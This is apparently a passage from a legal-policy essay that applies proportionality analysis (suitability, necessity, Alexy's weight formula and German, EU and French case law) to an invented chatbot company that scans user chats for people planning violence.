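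EDRi's first argument does not show that the measure is unsuitable. A measure only has to help to be suitable, and a flag that is wrong five times out of six can still be far better than picking passengers at random. The complaint about the missing limit is harder to answer.

Review largely protects the people whom the computer wrongly flags. The European Data Protection Board (2021), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, applied the 2019 percentages to Eurostat's passenger numbers for 2018. It estimated that the system would flag about 5.5 million people a year, of whom reviewers would clear 4.4 million and pass on about a million. The board acknowledged that some of the flights it counted may not have been part of the system. For the 4.4 million, the matter should end with an official looking at their booking. The requirement of reasonable suspicion applies to each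 person whose data leaves the unit, but it does not limit how many innocent people the unit may examine first. If the computer produced ten times as many wrong matches, the unit could still meet the requirement by hiring more reviewers.

Review is itself an intrusion. The Commission accepted that a false positive interferes with rights more than storing the data does, because a person looks at the file. That may be tolerable for a flight booking, but it is more intrusive for chatbot conversations, in which people discuss their illnesses, marriages and worst thoughts. Thönnes and Vavoula make this point about a Commission proposal to have platforms scan private messages for child sexual abuse. Under the proposal, strangers would read intimate messages without the users' knowledge. Thönnes and Vavoula think this arguably violates the essence of the right to privacy, even if the reviewer clears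 the user. In the scanner case, employees would read the chats of about 10,000 innocent people to find 90 planners.

Thönnes and Vavoula mention two biases that can make human review less effective. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's recommendation, and selective adherence is the tendency to accept the recommendations that fit the reviewer's own prejudices. Selective adherence is harder to detect, and members of negatively stereotyped minorities would suffer most from it.

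How well reviewers can correct wrong flags also depends on the task. Some passengers are wrongly matched because they share a name with a wanted person, and a date of birth can settle the question, though passenger files often lack one, as the data protection board complained. A chat reviewer has to judge whether someone means what they wrote, so it is optimistic to assume that reviewers would remove 95% of the wrong flags without dismissing any planners. If they also dismissed 30 of the 90 planners, 89% of the remaining flags would be wrong.

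A fixed maximum for false positives would be hard to defend because the acceptable number depends on what happens to the people flagged and how much harm the system prevents. Judges consider both at later steps. But since the Court made suitability depend on human review, it could have required governments to prove that the review works. Governments could report how often independent checkers agree with the reviewers, and how many of the people passed on to the police turn out to be involved in a crime.

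### The limit on self-learning systems

In paragraph 194, the Court held that the directive rules out "self-learning systems" that can change their own assessment process, including the criteria or their weights, without human intervention or review. The first reason is that criteria a system changes during use are not "pre-determined", as the directive's text requires.

Paragraph 195 gives two further reasons, both based on the fact that it may be impossible to understand why an opaque program flagged a passenger. This could make the human check that follows a match pointless, because a reviewer who cannot see the reason can only trust the program or start the assessment from scratch. It could also deprive the passenger of her right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the EU Charter, because she may be unable to show that the match was discriminatory.

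Scholars disagree about how far this limit extends. Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, calls it a de facto ban on machine learning to the extent that such systems do not guarantee an effective remedy. She contrasts this with Thönnes's narrower view that the ban covers only systems that both adapt without human intervention and are too opaque to challenge. On that reading, governments might get around the ban by finding "the right AI". Kuşkonmaz doubts this would be easy, because methods that help engineers interpret a model do not necessarily produce the explanation the law requires.

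A chat scanner built on a language model would fall between the two readings. Developers often leave such a model unchanged between versions. It then does not rewrite its own criteria, so it would seem to be outside the wording of paragraph 194, but it is still opaque. The phrase "pre-determined criteria" also comes from a law on air passengers and does not govern chatbots, whereas the right to a remedy applies throughout EU law. A court would therefore have more reason to ask whether a flagged user can find out why the scanner flagged her and dispute the flag than whether the model keeps learning. Quoting the passages behind each flag might help, though these may not be what led the model to flag her.

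### Evidence that a measure works

The Court accepted rather thin evidence that the passenger system was effective. The Commission's review contained case studies, including the arrest of a previously unknown passenger carrying 4 kg of heroin, whose booking matched criteria that officials had developed after earlier arrests. But the Commission conceded that the member states' statistics were unsuitable for "hard quantitative analysis", and that it was often impossible to separate the effect of passenger data from that of other evidence.

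The data protection board had already objected to this evidence in January 2021. Thirteen case studies without detailed circumstances, it argued, could not justify processing data on this scale. In one of them, the system had located a fugitive whom border guards would have identified anyway when they checked him against the EU's database of wanted people. The passenger data only gave the police more time to prepare. (The Commission considers this extra time often crucial to a successful arrest.)

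The fugitive's case suggests that a company defending its scanner should compare the results with what would have happened without it. If friends or teachers would have reported 60 of the 90 planners in time, the scanner identifies only 30 more, and perhaps gives an earlier warning about the other 60. The company also has to consider whether planners will avoid the scanner. Police forces told the Commission that criminals might switch to other forms of transport as airlines handed over more data. Someone who knows that a chatbot company scans chats can use another service or run an open-weight model on his own computer. The company would then see fewer flags and might wrongly conclude that it had prevented violence.

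Even the detection rate is hard to establish. The company can investigate the users it flags, but it doesn't know which unflagged users are planners. In the invented case, there are 10 planners among almost 10 million unflagged users. If the company investigated 100,000 of those users at random, it would have about a 90% chance of finding no planners. A claim that the scanner catches 90% of planners would therefore have to come from a test on known cases, such as the chats of people whom the police later arrested, and those people may not resemble the scanner's users.

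Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that accuracy scores cannot settle whether such a claim is justified. They distinguish three kinds of validity, each of which the scanner could lack:

- **Construct validity** means that the system measures what its operator claims it measures. If the people who labelled the training data marked chats as dangerous because of violent wording, the scanner detects violent language. Crime novelists use that too.
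- **Internal validity** means that the evidence supports the claimed relationship in the setting studied. If the dangerous chats in the training data all came from one forum, the scanner may have learned that forum's slang. Testing it on other chats from the same dataset would not reveal the problem.
- **External validity** means that the result carries over to the people and circumstances in which the operator will use the system. A scanner tested on English-speaking adults may perform much worse on teenagers writing in Turkish.

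More data of the same kind may not help. If a novelist and a planner write the same sentences, the company can't tell them apart by collecting more chats. It needs outside evidence, such as what investigators found when they looked into earlier flags.

Mukundan and colleagues want courts and regulators to consider this uncertainty when they assess suitability. A benefit that depends on an inference about a person should count only as far as evidence supports the inference. A benefit shown in some other way still counts. For example, if a trial found that offering a helpline after violent messages reduced violence, that measure would be suitable whether or not the classifier could identify people planning violence. They propose that institutions prepare a "Validity Case", which states each claim a system makes about people, the evidence for it, the uses that evidence permits and what happens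 if the evidence fails. They derive this duty from *Puttaswamy*, the Indian Supreme Court's 2017 privacy judgment, so for other legal systems it is a proposal. It would also require considerably more than the EU judges did in the passenger case.

The stricter standard suits AI oversight better, because a company can run tests before it scans anyone and record what becomes of each flag afterwards. The company would not need to know the exact number of planners. Mukundan and colleagues suggest that when evidence supports only a range of values, the regulator should ask whether the proposed action is justified across the whole range. With between 10 and 1,000 planners, a flag that survives review has between a 2% and a 64% chance of being correct. That might be enough to have a second reviewer look at the chat, but it is much weaker support for reporting every such user to the police, since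 at the lower end 98% of those reported would be innocent.

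## Necessity: whether a milder measure would do

A scanner that helps prevent violence can still be unlawful if a less intrusive measure would have achieved the same aim. At the necessity step, a court therefore compares the measure with its alternatives. In the Prussian case about the landowner's post, the alternative to removing the post was lighting it with a lamp.

Removing the post would have been slightly safer, since a lamp can go out. The Prussian judges accepted the lamp anyway, but modern courts usually state a harder condition for the milder measure to meet. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, for example, asks whether lawmakers could have chosen a means that was "equally effective" but restricted the right less. A court that takes "equally" literally would reject any milder measure that is even slightly less effective.

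### The equal-effectiveness problem

Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, takes the necessity test literally. David Bilchitz (2014), in *Necessity and proportionality*, quotes his view that an alternative counts only if it achieves the purpose with the same intensity and efficiency. An alternative that would cost the state more does not count either. The court reasoned this way in *Beit Sourik* (2004), a case about the route of the separation barrier between Israelis and Palestinians. The applicants proposed routes that would have done less harm to Palestinian villagers. The judges accepted the army's view that these routes offered less security, so the army's route passed the necessity test.

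On this strict reading, the step rules out an intrusive measure only if a milder one would prevent at least as much harm. If scanning every chat prevents 80 attacks and a much less intrusive scheme prevents 79, scanning every chat counts as necessary. More intrusive measures usually do remove a little more risk, so at this step a strict court will rarely disagree with a regulator who looks only at the harm prevented. The balancing step then has to provide nearly all of the right's protection.

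The outcome also depends on how the court describes the aim. Barak observes that the more specific the description, the harder it is to find a milder measure. If the scanner's aim is to find people who discuss violent plans with a chatbot, hardly anything except scanning will achieve it, but if the aim is to reduce violence, a crisis line or more police officers might also work.

Other courts have read "equally" loosely. A German regulation banned the sale of sweets that looked like chocolate but consisted mainly of puffed rice, so that shoppers would not buy them by mistake. The Federal Constitutional Court held that a label would protect shoppers equally well. That cannot be literally true, because some people don't read labels. Robert Alexy, who defends the ruling, writes that a label serves consumers "broadly equally well". But if "broadly" is enough, the necessity test already involves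 balancing, because somebody has to decide how many mistaken purchases are acceptable for the sake of the manufacturers' freedom.

The strict reading can also be too hard on governments. In 1979 Justice Harry Blackmun of the US Supreme Court remarked that only an unimaginative judge could fail to think of a slightly less drastic measure. Germany, for example, required health warnings on cigarette packets, and Alexy considers the case for them obvious. Bilchitz replies that a large advertising campaign paid for by the manufacturers might have worked better and required nothing on the packets. If so, a strict court would have had to strike the warnings down.

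Courts have mostly avoided this result by keeping the strict wording of the test but applying it less strictly. Canadian judges have asked only for a "reasonable basis" for believing that a measure is necessary. Some Israeli judges have expected the challenger to identify a specific milder alternative. The German court leaves lawmakers some discretion to judge necessity. The European Court of Human Rights went further in *James and Others* (1986). According to *Human Rights as Balancing Tools* (Christoffersen 2013), it held that strict necessity was not required and that the existence of alternatives was only one factor. Bilchitz objects that if a court keeps an unrealistic standard but relaxes the proof it demands, nobody knows what the evidence has to show, and the judgments become arbitrary. He sees a similar danger in the phrase "equally effective", which a court can read strictly to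 save a measure or loosely to strike it down.

### Bilchitz's middle reading

Bilchitz proposes to change the standard itself. A court would:

1. identify the feasible alternatives and explain what it means by feasible;
2. keep those that achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner", a phrase from the Supreme Court of Canada's *Hutterian Brethren* judgment (2009);
3. estimate how far each one restricts the right;
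4. decide which is best, considering both the aim and the right.

On the strict reading, the government's measure fails the necessity test only if an alternative would bring at least as much benefit and harm the right less. On Bilchitz's reading, the measure can also fail if the alternative would bring less benefit, provided that this benefit is still substantial and the reduction in harm to the right outweighs the benefit lost.

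This involves balancing, but less than the last step, where a court asks whether B justifies L at all. That step is still needed, for the reason Krauss gave in 1953. Bilchitz takes an example from Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the German court. A law that lets the police shoot a thief dead if nothing else will save the property passes the necessity test, however the test is interpreted.

Grimm thinks weighing belongs entirely in that last step. If judges do it earlier, he argues, they deceive themselves by making value judgments under a neutral-sounding heading. Bilchitz answers that the earlier steps involve value judgments anyway. In *S v Williams* (1995), the South African government defended whipping juvenile offenders partly by arguing that it lacked the staff and facilities for other punishments. The Constitutional Court considered existing resources, but also held that the state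 should make resources available to uphold constitutional values. Its view of what was feasible therefore depended partly on what it thought the state owed to children.

Bilchitz is right about this, and his version is closer to what judges do than Barak's. Its weak point is the threshold, because "real and substantial" doesn't specify whether an alternative must keep 90% of the benefit or 40%. In *Hutterian Brethren*, a small religious community objected to an Alberta rule that every driving licence must carry a photograph. The majority announced the "real and substantial" standard, then found that an exemption would compromise the fight against identity theft too much, and upheld the rule.

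A court can compare a measure with its alternatives at the necessity step or the balancing step. In *Beit Sourik* the judges ruled against the barrier's route only at the balancing step. Bilchitz notes that they relied on an alternative route with a little less security and much less harm, which is the comparison he would make under necessity. The choice of step matters more in countries such as Canada, where measures rarely fail at balancing. It may also affect how people decide. *Necessity or balancing*, an experimental study, found that people protected rights more in policy decisions when they asked whether less restrictive means existed than when they weighed the right against the public interest.

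### Data retention in the EU

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has used the necessity step against mass surveillance for more than a decade. The first major case, *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), concerned a 2006 directive that required phone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. The directive did not cover the content of messages. The Court accepted that the records were useful for investigating serious crime, even though some ways of communicating fell outside the directive. But it held that the fight against serious crime, "however fundamental", did not in itself make the retention necessary.

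The Court declared the directive invalid on several grounds. The directive covered practically the whole European population, including people with no link to serious crime, and made no exception for those bound by professional secrecy. It did not limit retention to a particular period, area or group of people. The police could obtain the records without prior approval from a court or independent body, and the directive did not require the length of storage to be based on objective criteria.

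The Court did not find that a narrower scheme would have helped the police as much. Such a finding would have been hard to support, because detectives often learn whose records they need only after a crime, when any records nobody kept are gone. The Court said it was applying a test of strict necessity, but its test was not Barak's. It also listed safeguards that would hinder the police little, such as prior approval, alongside one that would hinder them a great deal, excluding people with no link to crime. It did not say which omission would have been enough on its own to invalidate the scheme.

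The 2016 judgment *Tele2 Sverige* answered part of that question by holding that member states could not require general and indiscriminate retention either. Several governments complained that they had lost a tool they needed. The Court replied in two judgments on 6 October 2020, one of them *La Quadrature du Net* (summarised in its press release, *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation*, 2020). States still could not require general retention of traffic and location data as a standing precaution. To fight serious crime, they could order targeted retention, limited by objective criteria to certain groups or areas, and could order companies to preserve existing data after an offence or a reasonable suspicion of one.

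The Court made an exception for a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". A government facing such a threat may order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data, and may have computers analyse it. The order may last only as long as strictly necessary, though the government can extend it if the threat persists. A court or independent body must be able to review the order and make a binding decision.

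The strict reading cannot explain this exception. Targeted retention falls short of general retention by about the same amount whether the police are looking for terrorists or burglars, but the shortfall could cause more harm when they are looking for terrorists. If the size of the threat determines whether a milder measure is good enough, the judges are weighing risk against privacy within the necessity step. They weigh only broad classes of threat, however, so a government cannot justify general retention merely by showing that burglary has risen by 20%.

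The CJEU relaxed its position on one kind of data in a second case called *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024). The case concerned Hadopi, a French authority that used IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, to trace people who illegally shared copyrighted works. Agence Europe's *According to Advocate General Szpunar, administrative authority's access to identity data* reports that the Court's adviser would have allowed access where it was the only means of investigation. On that argument, the measure passes even a strict necessity test because no milder measure is available.

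The Court allowed states to require general retention of IP addresses to fight crime of any kind, on condition that nobody can draw precise conclusions about a person's private life from them (Court announcement, reproduced in IEU Monitoring's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-470/21*, 2024). La Quadrature du Net, the French association that brought the case, argues in *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) that the judgment weakens the earlier rulings and permits mass access for petty purposes. The judgment is consistent with those rulings if the intrusion really is slight, which depends on companies keeping the IP addresses separate from other data that would reveal what people read and write.

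### The French ban on social media for under-15s

In July 2026 the French parliament passed a law banning children under 15 from social media. Xinhua's *Le Conseil constitutionnel français censure l'interdiction des réseaux sociaux* (2026) reports that the ban was due to apply to new accounts from 1 September 2026 and to existing ones from 1 January 2027. Two groups of opposition deputies challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect. The Council's *Décision n° 2026-911 DC du 14 août 2026* (2026) struck down Article 1, which contained the ban.

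The Council accepted the aim. Lawmakers wanted to protect children from addiction, isolation, pornography, harassment and fraud, and this could justify limiting their access. But freedom of expression includes the freedom to use online services, so any restriction had to be suitable, necessary and proportionate. The Council gave two reasons why the ban was not:

- **It did not distinguish between services.** The ban applied whatever a platform's features, content, dangers or existing protections. Lawmakers had exempted online encyclopaedias, educational and scientific directories, and some platforms for open-source projects. They had not exempted messaging apps, multiplayer games with strong social features, or hobby and mutual-aid sites. The ban could therefore cover services whose risks to children nobody had established.
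- **It did not distinguish between children.** Parents had no way to lift the ban or allow particular services, and nobody was to consider a child's age, maturity or family situation.

The Council found a separate problem with privacy. A ban on children means that adults must prove their age too, and parliament had not set the conditions and limits for such checks.

The deputies had challenged only Article 1. The rest of the law survived, but the Council stated that it had not ruled on those provisions. In March, the Sénat, the upper house, had also added restrictions on phone use in upper secondary schools to the bill. The Council did not rule out all age limits or age checks. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *France : le Conseil constitutionnel censure l'interdiction des réseaux sociaux* (2026), the president's office promptly announced a new draft.

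A narrower version was available. The Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du lundi 26 janvier 2026* (2026) contains an earlier wording based partly on an official list of services likely to harm a child's development. A July report from the Sénat shows that lawmakers knew a general ban might fail as disproportionate, but also worried about a conflict with EU law.

The Council dealt with suitability, necessity and balancing in one sentence, so it did not say which of them the ban failed. It also did not ask whether a narrower ban would protect children equally well. It hardly needed to for the first fault, because if nobody has shown that a chess forum harms children, exempting the forum sacrifices no proven benefit, and even a strict court could require the exemption. Letting parents decide, however, would sacrifice some protection, since some parents would allow access to a service that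 then harmed their child. The Council must therefore have considered some loss of protection acceptable.

The decision also complicates the contrast between rights and risk, because a rights court struck down the ban partly because parliament had not graded it by risk. Canada's Bill C-34, which would keep under-16s from holding accounts on selected services, partly meets this objection, since a regulator could exempt services with adequate safeguards. But the Canadian Privacy Law Blog's *Why Bill C-34's Social Media Ban for Kids Is Unconstitutional* (2026) points out that the bill allows exemptions for services but not for individual children, and argues that it is likely to fail the Canadian version of the necessity step.

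### Alternatives to scanning every chat

Suppose the chatbot company starts with the harshest version of its scanner, which scans every chat, sends every flag straight to the police and keeps all chats for two years. This version prevents 80 of the 100 planned attacks. The table compares five alternatives, each replacing one part of the scheme. All the figures are invented. Under the loose reading used here, an alternative is acceptable if it prevents at least 72 attacks, which is 90% of 80.

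| Alternative | What users gain | Attacks prevented | Loss | Strict reading requires it? | Loose reading requires it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human review before referral | Police receive about 590 names instead of 10,090 | 80 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Short retention | The company deletes unflagged chats after 30 days | 79 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Court order before disclosure | A judge checks each case before the police learn a name | 74 | 6 | No | Yes |
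| Scanning only after other warning signs, such as a report from another user | The company scans 50,000 users instead of 10 million | 35 | 45 | No | No |
| Help inside the chat instead of referral | The company reports nobody | 20 | 60 | No | No |

Human review is no less effective in this example because the police act faster when they have fewer names to investigate, which makes up for the few planners whom reviewers wrongly dismiss. On Barak's version of the test, even this alternative might not count, because reviewers cost money.

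As the example of short retention shows, the strict reading demands so little that preventing one attack in 80 is enough to justify storing the chats of 10 million people for two years. But under the loose reading, a court that sets the threshold at 90% decides that up to eight attacks may go ahead for the sake of privacy, before it reaches the step where judges are supposed to discuss such trade-offs openly.

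The threshold also has to apply to all the safeguards combined. If the losses add up, the system still prevents 73 attacks with review, short retention and court orders in place, which is just enough. Another safeguard that reduced the number by two would pass easily on its own, but it would bring the total down to 71, below the threshold. A company could reduce the losses from court orders with an emergency procedure. In 2020, the CJEU allowed for urgency in real-time tracking of terrorism suspects, but still required a prompt review.

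Bilchitz's reading gives no clear answer on scanning after warning signs. Preventing 35 attacks is surely real and substantial, so this alternative would stay in the comparison. The court would then have to decide whether freeing 9.95 million people from scanning justifies accepting 45 attacks. Many judges would say no if each attack were likely to kill someone. Yet the data-retention judgments suggest the answer is yes, because they reject general measures against people with no link to serious crime, and the scanner reads content, which the 2006 directive did not cover. The CJEU did uphold the screening of all passengers on flights into and out of the EU, but a booking reveals much less than a conversation. The data-retention judgments concern state orders to telecoms companies, however, so they do not directly settle what a chatbot company may do on its own initiative.

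On these figures, help inside the chat is too weak to replace referral. Used alongside referral, it might prevent a few more attacks, and it would be a minor annoyance for most of the 10,000 innocent users. It could also warn someone planning an attack that the company has noticed him.

In practice, nobody could fill in the table this precisely. If the harshest version has an 80% chance of stopping each of 100 attacks, the number stopped in a year will typically vary by about four in either direction by chance alone. A one-year trial could not reliably detect a drop of six in the number of attacks stopped, let alone a drop of one. If the company has to prove that short retention would be less effective, it will probably fail, and the court will require short retention even on the strict reading. The users will likewise fail if they have to prove that short retention would be equally effective.

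Bilchitz wants both sides to put their leading alternatives before the court, with no general presumption in the government's favor. In AI oversight, the company should carry most of this burden, because only the company can try the milder version on part of its traffic and record what happens. A developer that could have limited a dangerous ability to vetted users, but removed it from the model instead, should also have to explain its choice.

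## Balancing: weighing a certain intrusion against an uncertain harm

If no milder measure would be enough, a court still has to decide whether the violence the scanner prevents justifies the loss of privacy. The company will certainly scan the chats of 10 million users, but nobody can be sure how many attacks this will prevent. The judges therefore have to compare two very different goods, privacy and life, and decide how much to discount the benefit to life because it is uncertain.

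### Alexy's laws and the weight formula

The best-known method is Alexy's weight formula. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, bases it on two laws of balancing:

- **Substantive law:** the more a measure damages one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one.
- **Epistemic law:** the more heavily a measure interferes with a constitutional right, the more certain its factual assumptions must be.

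A judge grades three factors on each side. The letter i marks the right the measure restricts, and j marks the principle the measure serves.

| Factor | Grades |
| --- | --- |
| Intensity of interference (Ii, Ij) | light 1, moderate 2, serious 4 |
| Abstract weight, which a principle has regardless of the case (Wi, Wj) | 1, 2 or 4 |
| Reliability of the factual assumptions (Ri, Rj) | reliable 1, plausible ½, not evidently false ¼ |

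The weight of the right in the case at hand is then:

W = (Ii × Wi × Ri) ÷ (Ij × Wj × Rj)

If W is above 1, the right wins and the measure is disproportionate. If W is below 1, the measure is justified. A result of exactly 1 is a tie, which Alexy treats as room for discretion. (This is stricter than the adaptation by Novelli and colleagues, which tolerates results of up to 4.)

Nobody is interfering with the principle that the measure serves, so Alexy defines Ij as the damage that principle would suffer if the state did not act. For the scanner, Ij is the harm victims would suffer if the company did not scan. Attacks that friends or teachers would have stopped anyway do not count.

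The grades double at each step because Alexy thinks rights become harder and harder to override as an interference becomes more severe. He illustrates this with a finer scale of nine grades, from 1 to 256. Imprisoning someone for life for dropping a cigar stub in the street combines the most severe interference with the most trivial reason, so freedom has a weight of 256. If he had numbered the grades from 1 to 9 and subtracted one side from the other, the result would have been 8, which would make the punishment look only moderately absurd.

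### Tobacco and cannabis

Alexy's easy case is the German rule on cigarette health warnings. The Federal Constitutional Court considered the rule a minor interference with the freedom to pursue an occupation, while the health risks of smoking were grave. With equal abstract weights and reliable facts, W is 1 ÷ 4, well below 1. A total ban on tobacco would be a serious interference, so W would be 4 ÷ 4, a tie.

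In the cannabis case, the legislature had criminalized cannabis products to protect public health, and the court conceded that nobody knew whether this was necessary. It upheld the ban because the legislature's assumptions were "maintainable", which Alexy equates with plausible, so Rj is ½. The ban certainly restricted people's liberty, so Ri is 1. The intensity for public health is at most 4, so the denominator is at most 4 × ½ = 2. Since the ban survived, W cannot have been above 1, so the court must have regarded the interference with liberty as moderate at most.

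Alexy presents this as a way to find a grade that the judges did not state. But he infers the grade from the outcome, and a judge who already wants to uphold a ban can do the same, calling the interference moderate because no higher grade would give the result she wants. The formula does not prevent this, but it does show readers which judgment she has to defend, namely that punishing people for having cannabis restricts their liberty only moderately.

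### The scanner in numbers

Suppose a judge is grading the scanner. The company searches private conversations without any grounds for suspicion, so the interference with privacy is serious (4). Privacy has a moderate abstract weight (2), and the scan is certain to happen (1). If the company does not scan and the attacks go ahead, people will die, so the harm to life is also serious (4). Life has the highest abstract weight (4). The judge now only has to grade how reliable the evidence is that scanning prevents attacks.

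| Evidence that scanning prevents attacks | Rj | W | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable | 1 | 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5 | Scanning wins |
| Plausible | ½ | 8 ÷ 8 = 1 | Tie |
| Not evidently false | ¼ | 8 ÷ 4 = 2 | Privacy wins |

A trial that compared scanned with unscanned traffic might make the evidence reliable. A few success stories, like those the European Commission collected about the passenger system, would be plausible at best. (The formula has no term for the number of people affected, so the results would be the same for 100 users as for 10 million.)

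The formula can also be rearranged to give the least reliable evidence that would still justify the scan:

Minimum Rj = (Ii × Wi × Ri) ÷ (Ij × Wj) = 8 ÷ 16 = ½

The minimum would fall to ¼ if the scan were only a moderate interference, and to ⅛, below the lowest grade, if it were light. Any evidence that is not evidently false would then be enough. These values illustrate the epistemic law that heavier interferences need better evidence.

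### False precision

The numbers may make a rough opinion look like a measurement. One way to check is to change them, and the table shows W for each grade of evidence after four such changes.

| Change | Reliable | Plausible | Not evidently false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Privacy has the same abstract weight as life | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| The scan is a moderate interference | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
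| Intensity and abstract weight run 1, 2, 3 instead of 1, 2, 4 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Intensity has nine grades, with privacy at 64 and life at 256 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Two of these changes reflect real legal disagreements about whether privacy matters less than life in the abstract and how intrusive an automatic scan is. Numbering the grades 1, 2, 3 reflects no disagreement about the case, yet it turns the tie into a win for privacy. The nine-grade scale adds some information, because it separates a "less serious" interference with privacy from a "very serious" one with life, while the three-grade scale calls both serious. But it also gives intensity a far greater range than the other two factors, so scanning wins even on the weakest evidence.

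The original result for reliable evidence is more robust because life then scores at least as high as privacy on all three factors. The balance therefore favors scanning whatever numbers a judge uses, as long as higher grades get higher numbers. With weaker evidence, life scores higher on abstract weight but privacy scores higher on reliability, and the words "moderate" and "plausible" don't indicate which difference matters more. No constitution specifies how many grades of reliability equal one grade of abstract weight, so someone has to decide, and the formula sets the rate at one to one.

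Alexy concedes much of this. He says that nobody can measure intensity or importance on a continuous scale, and that judges sometimes struggle to distinguish even a light interference from a serious one. He thinks nine grades are about the limit, because nobody would understand a grade such as "seriously slightly moderate". On his account, the real premises are judgments rather than numbers, and the arithmetic only illustrates how those judgments fit together.

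That is a good reply in the tobacco case, where any sensible numbers produce the same answer. It is weaker for the scanner, where merely plausible evidence produces a tie only because of the numbers assigned to the grades. A court using the formula could test several defensible gradings, as in the table, and rely on the result only if they all produced the same one. Otherwise the judges would have to explain their choice in words.

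### Reliable evidence of an unlikely harm

How probable a harm is and how reliable the evidence for that probability is are separate questions. Suppose one company has followed up thousands of flags and established that 2% of the people its reviewers refer to the police would otherwise have carried out an attack. Another company has no data, but its head of security guesses that the figure is 50%. The 2% estimate is much more reliable, even though the probability is lower.

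If the other grades stay the same, the first company gets a W of 0.5 and may scan, while the company with the guess gets a W of 2 and may not scan. A careful judge might well agree with that. But the formula would also give 0.5 if the first company had reliably established a figure of 0.002%, because it has no separate variable for probability.

A judge could account for probability by grading a very unlikely death as a light harm. For the company with good data, W would then be 8 ÷ (1 × 4 × 1) = 2, and privacy would prevail. The outcome therefore depends on whether the judge makes this adjustment, and Alexy's 2003 article gives no rule for when to do so. The intensity scale is also too coarse to reflect differences in probability, because its highest grade is only four times its lowest. In the chat example, the chance that a user is a planner ranges from one in 100,000 before the scan to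 about 15% after review.

The judge also risks counting the same doubt twice. If she lowers the intensity to 1 because an attack is unlikely, and lowers reliability to ¼ because nobody knows how unlikely, W rises to 8. Some of that increase may be justified, but she should check that the two reductions rest on different reasons. The *Dennis* formula has the opposite gap, with a term for probability but none for how well anybody knows it.

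### The search for sleeper terrorists

German constitutional law treats the two questions separately. The leading case, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006), concerned a mass search of personal data after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some of the attackers had lived in Germany, and the police were looking for "sleepers", terrorists who live inconspicuously until they strike.

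In October 2001 a court in Düsseldorf ordered universities, residents' registration offices and the national register of foreigners to hand over data on men of roughly student age and somewhat older. The police of North Rhine-Westphalia received about 5.2 million records. A computer search for Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who had studied and came from certain Muslim-majority countries produced 11,004 matches. The Federal Criminal Police Office collected almost 32,000 such records from all over Germany and compared them with other data, such as lists of people with pilot's licences. By the time of the decision in 2006, the search had not led to a single sleeper.

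A Moroccan student at Duisburg University challenged the order. The judges accepted that the search was necessary. They also accepted that it was suitable, although it affected a great many people and produced useful information in few cases. The outcome therefore depended on balancing.

The state law required a "present danger", which normally means harm has begun or is almost certain to occur very soon. The lower courts had relaxed this requirement because a terrorist attack would be so devastating. According to the Federal Constitutional Court, one of them thought it enough that particularly serious harm was "not excluded", and another accepted a "distant possibility" of harm.

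The constitutional judges held that the graver the threatened harm and the lighter the interference, the less probable the harm and the less certain the facts behind the suspicion need to be. The court treats probability and factual certainty as separate requirements. Even when the most important interests are at stake, the state must still show a "sufficient probability" of harm and base a serious interference on specific facts.

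This kind of search required at least a "specific danger", meaning that harm was sufficiently likely to occur in the foreseeable future. The judges did not require a present danger, because such searches take time and would usually come too late if the police had to wait for one. But the general threat of terrorism since 2001 was not enough, and there had to be facts suggesting, for example, that somebody was preparing an attack. The judges upheld the law on this reading and set aside the lower courts' decisions.

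The Federal Constitutional Court's reason for the minimum applies to any formula that multiplies gravity by probability. The state has a duty to protect its citizens, and it is always possible to imagine a greater harm. If that duty could outweigh every objection, the court reasoned, balancing would have no effect, and proportionality would protect people only against unsuitable or unnecessary measures. A regulator who uses expected risk would treat a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths the same as one certain death, but a German court would first ask what facts suggest that the million deaths might occur.

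Six of the eight judges supported the ruling against the lower courts. In her dissent, Justice Haas argued that the interference was minor, because the men had already disclosed the data and a computer compared it within seconds. She held that the required probability should fall as the possible damage rises, and that the evidence of a terrorist threat in 2001 was sufficient. She also argued that security is a precondition of freedom, even for the people whose records the police searched.

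Haas has a point that under the majority's rule the police may have to wait until it is too late, because sleepers avoid attention and may leave no specific facts to act on. Nor does the search's failure prove the majority right, since nobody knew in October 2001 that it would fail. But her argument depends heavily on the interference being light. The majority considered it severe, because the police could link data from almost any source, the men had done nothing to attract suspicion, and a search by religion and origin could stigmatise Muslims. If it was severe, "not excluded" was too weak a basis under the epistemic law as well.

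The scanner raises a difficulty that the German judges did not have to resolve. If 100 of the 10 million users are planning violence, somebody will almost certainly attempt an attack, although any particular user is very unlikely to. A government that ordered the scan could therefore claim a very high probability of harm. A court would probably reply that this is a general threat, like that of terrorism after 2001, because the claim does not rest on evidence of a particular plot. The government would have a better case if it had evidence that a certain group was using the chatbot to prepare an attack. The judges also recognised a "permanent danger", in which harm might occur at any time over a longer period, but that too requires specific facts.

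### Police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) concerned software that searches the police's own files. The state of Hesse had bought Gotham from the American company Palantir in 2017 and ran it as hessenDATA. It combined case files, records on suspects, telephone traffic data and data from seized phones. About 2,100 people had access, and the police used it in around 14,000 cases a year, 12,000 of them to prevent future crimes as a precaution rather than to avert an existing danger. Hamburg had passed a similar law but had not yet used it.

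The measure again passed the suitability and necessity steps, so balancing decided the case. The judges held that analysing stored data can interfere with rights separately from collecting it, because the software can produce knowledge about a person that no officer could have worked out by hand. If that interference is serious, the police may use the software only to protect particularly weighty interests, and only when there is at least a "sufficiently identifiable danger" to those interests. The precautionary powers in both states were unconstitutional because they lacked such a threshold.

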